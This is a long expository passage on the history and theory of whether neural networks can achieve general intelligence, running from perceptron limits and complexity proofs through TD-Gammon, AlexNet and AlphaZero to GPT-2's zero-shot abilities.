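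One of their examples was telling whether a figure is in one piece. Suppose a figure has three long horizontal bars. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and a second stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is in one piece if the strokes go to different bars, but if both go up or both go down, one bar is not attached to the others.

No small patch covers both ends. Moving the left stroke from up to down therefore changes the output unit's sum by some amount a, moving the right stroke changes it by some amount b, and moving both changes it by exactly a + b. Let S be the sum when both strokes go up. The figure is then in two pieces, so S must not exceed the threshold θ. Moving only one stroke connects the figure, so S + a and S + b must both exceed θ. Adding these two inequalities gives 2S + a + b > 2θ, and because S is at most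 θ, S + a + b must exceed θ too. But S + a + b is the sum when both strokes go down, and it must not exceed θ because the figure is again in two pieces. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so neither more training nor more detectors of the same kind would help.

The proof for exclusive-or, where the output must turn on when exactly one of two inputs is on, uses the same arithmetic. Here S is the sum with both inputs off, and a and b are the two weights. A network with two hidden units can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on, the other turns on only if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first.

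| Inputs on | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers changed the problem. They offered only their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it.

In 2008 a commenter signing as Marvin Minsky wrote under a blog post that even a multilayer network couldn't tell whether a figure was in one piece unless it had about as many layers as the picture had points, though he said he had no decent proof. The claim was wrong, because a network can double the distance it checks at each stage. One group of units can record which points touch, the next can compute which points lie within two steps of each other, and the next within four. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, fourteen doublings of two layers each are enough, which makes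 28 layers rather than about 10,000. But each doubling takes about a trillion units, so the method is impractical.

### Any function, at a price

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, given enough units. This result is called the universal approximation theorem. The reason it holds is easy to see for a network with one input. An S-shaped unit with a very large weight acts as a step. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a bump, and a row of bumps of the right heights approximates any continuous curve, like a bar chart.

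The number of bumps needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten per input, two inputs need 100 bumps, and the 784 pixels of a digit image need a 1 followed by 784 zeros. A network built this way amounts to Chollet's lookup table. Functions with more structure can need far fewer hidden units. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for functions without too much rapid variation, the squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of hidden units, however many inputs there are.

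Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that present kinds of network cannot produce AGI at any scale, and that the universal approximation theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. That is a fair objection to anyone who cites the theorem as a guarantee of intelligence. The theorem is still useful against sceptics who claim that a large enough network couldn't represent some ordinary ability, because they have to explain why it doesn't apply. For this reason, Guerzhoy reads most such claims as being about learning.

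A network without loops also does a fixed amount of computation on each input, while a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself and can keep computing. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

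Siegelmann and Sontag's construction stores the network's memory in the digits of a single unit's output. In base 4, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313. To store another bit, the network divides by four and adds a new first digit. To remove one, it multiplies by four and drops the digit. This needs unlimited precision. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough to store about twelve bits this way. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that realistic noise also reduces such a network to a machine with a fixed number of states. Laptops have finite memory too, but they can reliably use billions of bytes. Siegelmann and Sontag also worked out their weights by hand, so their result is not evidence that training would find them.

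### The pessimism of about 1990

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output, all simple on-off units, and any number of inputs. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the weights gets every example in a given list right. They proved that this is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, no method solves it efficiently in every case. This difficulty with only three units makes training a network of a billion look hopeless.

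In practice, large networks turned out to be easier to train. Blum and Rivest's proof depends on a network that is barely big enough, and they also gave a case where a more powerful network was easier to train. A network with one hidden unit per example can memorize any list of examples. Around 2018, several groups proved that ordinary training reduces the error on the training examples to zero if the network is wide enough, although those proofs required networks far wider than anyone used.

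Fitting old examples doesn't guarantee getting new ones right, and a stronger result about learning to do the latter still stands. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that an efficient way to learn everything a modest network of on-off units can compute would also break standard encryption. This holds even if the learner uses a bigger network. But cryptographers chose the functions in their proof because they are hard, and there is no particular reason to think recognizing a face is hard in the same way.

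The statisticians' objection was more worrying, because it was about typical cases. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the expected error of a learning method into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers change with the sample of data. If the right answer is 10, a rigid method that always gives 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A flexible method that gives 7, 10 or 13 equally often, depending on the sample, has no bias and a variance of 6. Geman and colleagues expected that a network flexible enough to learn a hard task from scratch would need impracticably many examples. They called the networks of the time "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception, and thought that designers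 would have to build in the important structure.

The bias-variance formula is an identity, so it still holds, but the assumption that variance keeps growing as a network gains weights was wrong. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described "double descent". As a model grows, its error on new cases falls, then rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again, often below the earlier low.

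A small example shows how extra weights can help. A model has to fit one measurement whose true value is 0 but which was misread as 1. If the model has a single weight, and its input was 0.1 for that measurement, the weight must be 10, so a new case with an input of 1 gets the absurd answer 10. With a second weight, whose input was 1 for that measurement, many pairs of weights fit. The smallest pair is roughly 0.1 and 1, which gives about 1.1 for a new case with both inputs at 1. In simple models like this one, training that starts with the weights at zero finds this smallest pair by itself. The second input was deliberately chosen to be large, but among thousands of extra inputs some usually are.

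Geman and colleagues were wrong that flexibility itself would make large networks fail, but closer to right that such networks would need a great deal of data. Today's language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Researchers in that period also worried about the fading error signal. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed in 1994 how badly it affects recurrent networks, where the signal has to travel back through every time step. After 100 steps, a signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows almost 14,000-fold and ruins the weights. A network reading a long sentence could therefore hardly learn that the first word mattered for the last.

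In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber fixed the cause of this problem with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells whose contents carry over from step to step by addition, so the multiplier along that path is exactly 1. Later versions let the network learn when to forget, which can lower the multiplier, but even at 0.99 over a third of the signal survives 100 steps.

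Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, apply a similar idea to layers. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so the error signal always has a direct path back. If each block changes the size of the signal by at most 1%, then after 100 blocks the signal is between 37% and 270% of its original size. The researchers trained networks of 152 layers, though they doubted that fading signals were the main difficulty in the deep networks they had compared. Transformers use residual connections throughout.

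The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible pattern in the world. With two unseen yes-or-no cases, there are four possible pairs of answers, and any guess gets one of the two right on average. The theorem applies just as much to people, who plainly do learn, so it doesn't rule out general intelligence in neural networks. The world isn't an average over all possible patterns, and a method works if its built-in leanings, its "inductive bias", suit the patterns that do occur.

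### One pass through a transformer, and many

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer can compute in one pass only what fixed-depth circuits of threshold units can compute. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. Most theorists believe, but have not proved, that they cannot do some tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as keeping track of five cups through a long series of swaps.

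The limit applies to sequences of unbounded length and may not constrain models on shorter ones. If a model combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, it can process 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. A model with a hundred layers could therefore in principle track long shuffles in a single pass, though it might not learn this method in training.

Chain of thought removes most of the restriction. A model that writes down where the cups are after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that slightly idealized transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, when the number of steps they may write is polynomial in the length of the problem. Minsky complained that networks lack short-term memory. He was right about networks that answer in one go, but the written text gives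 a model that memory.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has objected that errors pile up when a model writes one piece at a time. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time, the whole chain is right about 37% of the time. This calculation holds only if errors are independent and the model never notices and corrects one. People doing long sums can also make a mistake at any step, but they check their work. Experiments can measure how often models catch their own mistakes.

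### Is learning to be like people intractable?

The most ambitious recent attempt at a proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). These cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. If they were right, most of the experiments and benchmarks discussed below would hardly matter.

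Their argument starts generously. Human cognition becomes a mapping from situations to behaviours, and an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, may draw as many examples of it as she has time for. Any method of learning is allowed. She has to find a program of limited length that, for a new situation s, produces one of the behaviours a person might show, with

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A is her program, B is the set of all behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and she only needs to beat that by a margin ε(n) that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer. Someone who doubts that the mind is a computation would reject this set-up, but otherwise it favours Ingenia, so a proof that she still fails would be impressive.

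The next step uses a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made up of a string of bits and a yes or no. Either some short program always predicts the yes or no from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on this source and test the result on fresh pairs. The method would succeed exactly when a good program existed, so she would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. On standard assumptions nobody can do that, so the method cannot exist.

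*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) pointed out that the proof goes wrong at this step. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour, and uses the same letter for both. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on encrypted data. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that some patterns that look learnable are not, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

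Guerzhoy also notes that the mathematics would be the same if "human-like cognition" were replaced with "recognizing the images in ImageNet". The proof would then imply that learning to recognize those images is intractable, but networks do recognize them. With a similar substitution, it would imply that learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey is intractable.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary. But chess players make legal moves, and photographs have edges and objects, so anyone who argues this must show that such structure doesn't help with learning. One might instead argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can carry out encryption with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easy if the data include the written steps, and that removing both the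 steps and the secret key makes it impossible for an uninteresting reason, because no person could guess the key either.

Inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method, would also be a problem for any repair. According to Neerlandistiek's (2024) report of a talk by van Rooij, the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every learning method that works in practice makes such assumptions. Image networks, for instance, assume that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture.

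None of this proves that human-like cognition is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The theorem is also about imitating people. A system could match a well-educated adult on most tasks while behaving quite unlike one, so even a repaired proof might not apply to the broad reading of general intelligence.

In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy turns the argument against the sceptics. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is slightly too strong, because evolution only had to produce some intelligent creature, which may be much easier than copying a particular one from samples of its behaviour.

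### Rooms, theorems and sponges

Philosophers have older arguments from principle, and Bui draws on two of them to conclude that networks are "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding".

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book that tells him which symbols to send out in response to the symbols he receives. His replies seem fluent to Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual answer is that the man is one part of a system, and the whole system might understand even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorize the book and still know no Chinese. Either way, Searle assumes that the room's replies are fluent, so his argument bears only on definitions of general intelligence that require understanding. It also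 counts equally against symbolic AI, which Searle had in mind.

The Gödelian argument, from John Lucas and later Roger Penrose, begins with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so a mathematician isn't such a system. But she can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind. A trained network makes mistakes in arithmetic, as people do, and is hardly a consistent set of axioms. Bui's own paper has an appendix arguing against the Gödelian argument.

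Bui's remaining objection is that networks are "static function approximators", like a sophisticated sponge. The weights of a language model do normally stay fixed while people use it, which matters for the doubt about learning new things. But "static" is misleading, because a model that reads its own earlier steps doesn't compute the same thing at every step.

*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) also argues that deep networks are inherently poor candidates for AGI, but some of its evidence is about particular programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, whereas human beginners cope with a new map at once. This illustrates the doubt about one task per network well, but it doesn't establish anything about the nature of networks. The version DeepMind published later in 2019 played all three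 races, using a separate network for each.

### The brain as proof of possibility

The simplest argument in favour is that the brain is a neural network and people are generally intelligent, so some neural network can be generally intelligent. Penrose would reject this, since he thinks the brain may do something no ordinary computer can. Most sceptics, including Minsky, accept the argument as long as it isn't taken to show that every kind of neural network can be generally intelligent.

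Biological neurons are much more complicated than the units in an artificial network. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to match a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. This suggests that matching a brain would take more artificial units than the brain has neurons, but not that the brain is a different kind of system. The argument still doesn't show whether backpropagation, or any other known training method, would find the right network.

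Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later became known for warning that it could kill everyone, criticized the analogy between neural networks and brains in two 2008 blog posts. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he said that a programmer's "neurons" resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He also pointed out that earthworms have neurons, so sharing one feature with the brain is no reason to expect similar intelligence. *Failure by Analogy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, whereas the Wright brothers could calculate the lift on their wings without referring to birds. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to a long period of natural selection, and be made of neurons only because no better material was available to evolution.

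This argument is right as a reply to someone who expects intelligence from a network just because it is large and tangled. Commenters objected that hardly any researcher believed that, and Yudkowsky cited a company that had raised millions on a similar idea. One commenter said that analogies are good for generating guesses, which then need testing. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, even if they were a poor guide to building a flying machine.

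After neural networks succeeded, people disputed whether Yudkowsky had also predicted that they would fail. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, collected Yudkowsky's remarks from the period, including that he was "no fan of neurons", and asked whether someone who expected the later revolution would have written them. Defenders answer that he was mocking bad arguments and marketing. They point out that he admired a running robot controlled by a network of about twenty neurons, and that the networks of 2008 did need further inventions. Turner replies that the robot's builders understood every one of its neurons, so it is nothing like a language model. One defender says that Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone, was wrong about timing, because networks at the time had achieved little beyond recognizing handwritten digits.

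Turner seems to have the stronger case here. The argument from analogy leaves open whether networks would work, but Yudkowsky went further in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, writing that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without pointing to a brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. In 2023 he told a TED audience that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away. In an interview with Lex Fridman the same year, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected this approach to go, and that he had been wrong about what stacking more transformer layers would do.

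## Demonstrations from 1987 to 2018

Proofs had not settled whether ordinary training would find good weights for tasks people care about, so researchers had to build networks and test them. By the late 1990s they had four well-known successes, with networks that could read text aloud, drive, play backgammon and recognise handwriting. A sceptic could accept all four and still doubt that they brought general intelligence close.

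### Four networks

NETtalk, described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987), turned written English into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same speaker, it got 78% right. At 78%, if errors are independent, it would get a word with five sounds entirely right only about 29% of the time. A commercial synthesizer produced the audible speech from the network's output.

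Still, NETtalk did more than memorize its training words. After training on 1,000 common words, a version with 120 hidden units got 77% of the sounds right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the 80-unit network held about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary needed nearly two million. Even the larger network was far too small to store the kind of lookup table Chollet imagined, so it must have used regularities in English spelling.

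ALVINN was a neural network that steered a van. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a version in 1990 with 960 inputs for a coarse camera or laser image, five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions, or about 5,000 weights. It learned in roughly five minutes by copying a human driver. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, copying one doesn't teach the network how to return there after straying. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift and rotate each image in 14 ways, as if the van had strayed, and calculate the steering that would correct each error. After about 50 rounds of this, the network could drive unfamiliar stretches of the road at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. ALVINN later reached 55 miles per hour on highways in light traffic, according to VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN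 YARF MANIAC*.

On one dirt road with faint edges, ALVINN's network learned to steer mainly by a ditch on the right. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau found it more efficient to train a separate network for each kind of road, and he wrote a rule for when an obstacle-avoiding network should override a road-following one. ALVINN therefore fitted Minsky's complaint about single-task networks, but it also resembled the managed collection of specialists he had wanted.

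TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network estimates the likely result of the game from each position, and the program plays the move that leads to the best estimate. Training then moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning in one position and 50% in the next, the first estimate was probably too high. At the end of the game, the real result is used to correct the last estimate. Each correction also adjusts the estimates for earlier positions, by an amount that shrinks by a fixed factor with each step back.

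The first version of TD-Gammon had 40 hidden units, about 8,000 weights and no built-in knowledge of strategy. After 200,000 games it matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features such as the strength of a blockade. Adding those features to the self-taught network made it much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. That version had 80 hidden units and had played 1.5 million practice games, according to the encyclopedia entry *TD Gammon*. Experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

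It was unclear how well this approach would work beyond backgammon. Tesauro thought the dice helped by forcing the program to explore varied positions and by making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. A much cruder method, which made random changes to a network's weights and kept those that won, later produced a decent backgammon player too, so the success was probably due in part to the game itself. Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski tried the approach on Go, which has no dice, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. A plain network needed 659,000 training games to narrowly beat a weak program.

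*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a convolutional network that recognized handwritten characters and was used commercially. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so once it learns to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. Because of this sharing, LeNet-5 had only 60,000 weights to learn for about 345,000 connections. It trained on 60,000 digits for two to three days on one processor and misread 0.95% of new ones, or 0.8% when the training set included distorted copies.

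Banks considered an automatic cheque reader worthwhile if it could read half of all cheques with under 1% errors and leave the rest to clerks. The system built around LeNet-5 was among the first to meet this standard, and by 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a month. The network classified single characters, while other modules, partly hand-designed, found the amount on the cheque, cut it into possible characters and rejected sequences that could not be an amount.

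LeNet-5 supported the statisticians' advice to build in structure, since an ordinary network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7% of the same digits. But LeCun and colleagues also found that enlarging the ordinary network to 1,000 hidden units, or about 800,000 weights for 60,000 images, slightly improved its results, which the statisticians' theory did not predict. They called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many weights did reasonably well on new digits.

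### Why researchers moved to support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Suppose the examples are points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. No single cut separates them. Adding the square of each number as a second measurement gives 4, 4 and 0, and a boundary where the square equals 2 separates the classes with the widest gap. SVMs can use millions of added measurements without computing them, because a formula called a kernel gives the similarity of two examples directly.

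Training an SVM has one best solution, which standard methods find, whereas a network's result depends on its random starting weights and many design choices. SVMs also came with a theory, due largely to Vladimir Vapnik, that linked the width of the gap to errors on new cases. On the digits, the best variant got only 0.8% wrong, as good as LeNet-5 trained with distorted examples. LeCun and colleagues found the accuracy of even an ordinary SVM remarkable, because it had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way.

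SVMs were a sensible choice for the small datasets most researchers had. In 1995 Vapnik bet his Bell Labs colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. Vapnik lost, but Jackel also lost a companion bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked so well.

But SVMs scaled badly. An ordinary SVM needed 14 million multiplications to recognize a digit, about 35 times as many as LeNet-5, and training became slow with very many examples. LeCun and colleagues predicted in 1998 that neural networks' advantage would grow as databases got larger.

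### AlexNet, Atari and Go

The ImageNet contest tested that prediction on photographs. A program made five guesses at the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%, according to the online summary *AlexNet*. AlexNet learned everything from the pixels, whereas its leading rivals fed hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures to a separate classifier. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights that trained on 1.2 million images. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks, but one alone had an error rate of about 18% and would still have won easily.

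In 2015 the company DeepMind reported that one design, with the same settings for every game, had learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. On 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. It practiced each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester practiced for two hours. It made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring. Communications of the ACM notes that games suit this kind of training because the score is automatic and nobody has to label examples.

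DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It had first learned to imitate the moves in some 30 million positions from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It started from the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
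2. A search follows promising lines of play. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n). Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c sets how much to explore. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. In training this happened 800 times before each move.
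3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search tried most.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's counts and its estimates towards the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds good replies to the first move, so it tries that move 200 times, the second 560 times and the third 40 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the shares of tries each move received, which are 25%, 70% and 5%. The next search starts from a better guess and can search further ahead with the same number of tries.

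Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours on thousands of specialized processors and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Tesauro had expected self-taught programs to need an outside source of noise in games without dice. AlphaZero's search provided this by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search.

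### New ideas or more computing power?

| Network | Weights | Training data | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 60,000 | 60,000 images | 3 × 10¹² |
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 1.2 million images | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | About 23 million | 44 million games against itself | 10²² |

The operation counts are rough estimates based on each network's size and how often it ran. At the speed of LeNet-5's processor, training AlexNet would have taken more than a thousand years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 researchers had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Even with those later methods, training would have been impractical on LeNet-5's processor, taking about 26 years.

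AlexNet was in large part a bigger LeNet, though its new parts also mattered. In one test, a smaller network learned about six times faster with rectifiers than with S-shaped units, and randomly switching off half the units in some layers during training reduced memorization. But AlexNet's designers wrote in 2012 that they expected better results just from waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets. For images, most of the gain seems to have come from computation and data.

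Ideas accounted for more of the progress in games. DeepMind found that residual connections improved AlphaGo by about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and that merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning roughly 97% of the time. Search mattered even more. Without it, the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015, so much of these programs' strength came from search, which isn't a neural network. The ideas also depended on the hardware, since over 99% of AlphaZero's computation went into playing the games it learned from.

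### One task at a time

By 2018, there was strong evidence that neural networks could be trained at scale. Researchers had used backpropagation to train networks with tens of millions of weights, and much the same method worked for photographs, speech, video games and board games.

The method was general, but each trained network was still narrow. AlphaZero had one network for chess and another for Go, and DeepMind trained a new one for every Atari game. Image networks were a partial exception. In 2013 Jeff Donahue and colleagues froze the weights of a network like AlexNet and trained only a simple classifier, such as an SVM, on its internal signals. This beat specialized methods at recognizing bird species and types of scene. Contrary to Minsky's expectation, researchers could adapt the network to new tasks while leaving nearly all its weights unchanged.

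Small changes to a task could still ruin a network's performance. When researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly higher in the Atari game Breakout, an agent that had mastered the original game failed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice, and AlexNet then labelled a school bus an ostrich. The weakness extended to Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that human amateurs could beat, yet it won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program that learned in a similar way to AlphaZero.

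Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, cited failures like these in a broader critique, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He listed ten problems, among them that deep networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations, have no natural way to handle nested structure such as a clause within a clause, and do not separate causes from correlations. One of his examples was the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 and under 21. People given this definition can tell at once whether they have one, while a deep network of the time would need many labelled examples. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything beyond deep learning.

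Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that Marcus had barely mentioned achievements such as machine translation. He said that networks, many of them LSTMs, could read a sentence, represent it internally and translate it better than any symbolic system had. Other critics pointed out that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had named hierarchy as a strength of deep networks. Marcus answered that the three researchers meant combining edges into parts and parts into objects, which is different from keeping track of who did what to whom in a nested sentence. In another paper that month, he argued that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, since its designers had built in tree search.

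Dietterich's example counts against the idea that networks could only sort things into fixed categories, but it doesn't show that they could learn a word from its definition. Marcus described the networks of 2018 fairly well. His case for adding symbolic methods was weaker, because nearly all his evidence came from networks that had learned a single task, which is weak evidence of how a network would behave after learning from a much wider range of material.

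## GPT-2 and the dispute over what it showed

In February 2019, a year after Marcus listed his ten problems, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers that had learned from an enormous variety of text. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word. By current standards it is small and bad at almost everything. But the same weights could produce translations, summaries and answers to questions, though no one had trained it for these tasks, and people argued for years about what that meant.

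### How predicting words turns into doing tasks

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted text on as many subjects as possible. They collected web pages whose links had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit, a rough sign that somebody found the page worth reading. After cleaning, they had about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many of the usual tests draw on it.

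A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one given everything before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training raises this probability for the texts in the collection, some of which include translations. One web page quoted the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then gave the English in brackets. A network that can translate will predict the words in brackets better than one that can't, so training pushes the network slightly towards translating, even though the formula has no term for translation. The same goes for summaries, quizzes and anything else people write down. Radford and colleagues noted that, in principle, a model that predicts all text as well as possible must also predict the answers as well as possible, since the answers are part of the text. They didn't know how close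 a real network would get to this ideal.

To give GPT-2 a task, the user writes the start of a text whose natural continuation is the answer, without changing the model's weights. For translation, Radford and colleagues gave it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence followed only by an equals sign. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people on the web write this ("too long; didn't read") before a summary.

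### What it could and couldn't do

GPT-2 was best at predicting text, the task it was trained on. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If a model gives three successive correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard language modelling tests without training on them. On one, which requires guessing the last word of a passage from a long stretch of context, it cut the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6.

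On other tasks its results ranged from respectable to dismal.

| Task | GPT-2 | Simple method | Strong system of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 63.2% | – | 59.2% |
| Questions about a passage (out of 100) | 55 | – | Near 89, the human score |
| Summarizing news (out of 100) | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences) | 32.8 |
| French to English (out of 100) | 11.5 | – | 33.5 |
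| Factual questions | 4.1% | 1.0% (commonest answer) | 30 to 50% |

The three scores out of 100 measure overlap with answers, summaries or translations that people wrote. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. Radford and colleagues found that it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its summaries confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. It did slightly worse at translating English to French than a method that replaced each word using a dictionary. Its ability to translate at all was still surprising, because Radford and colleagues had removed the non-English pages from its training data. A later search found only 10 megabytes of French, about a five-hundredth of what other researchers used.

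The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, answered 14 out of 100 correctly without looking anything up. GPT-2's confidence was at least informative, since the model got 63% right among the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest.

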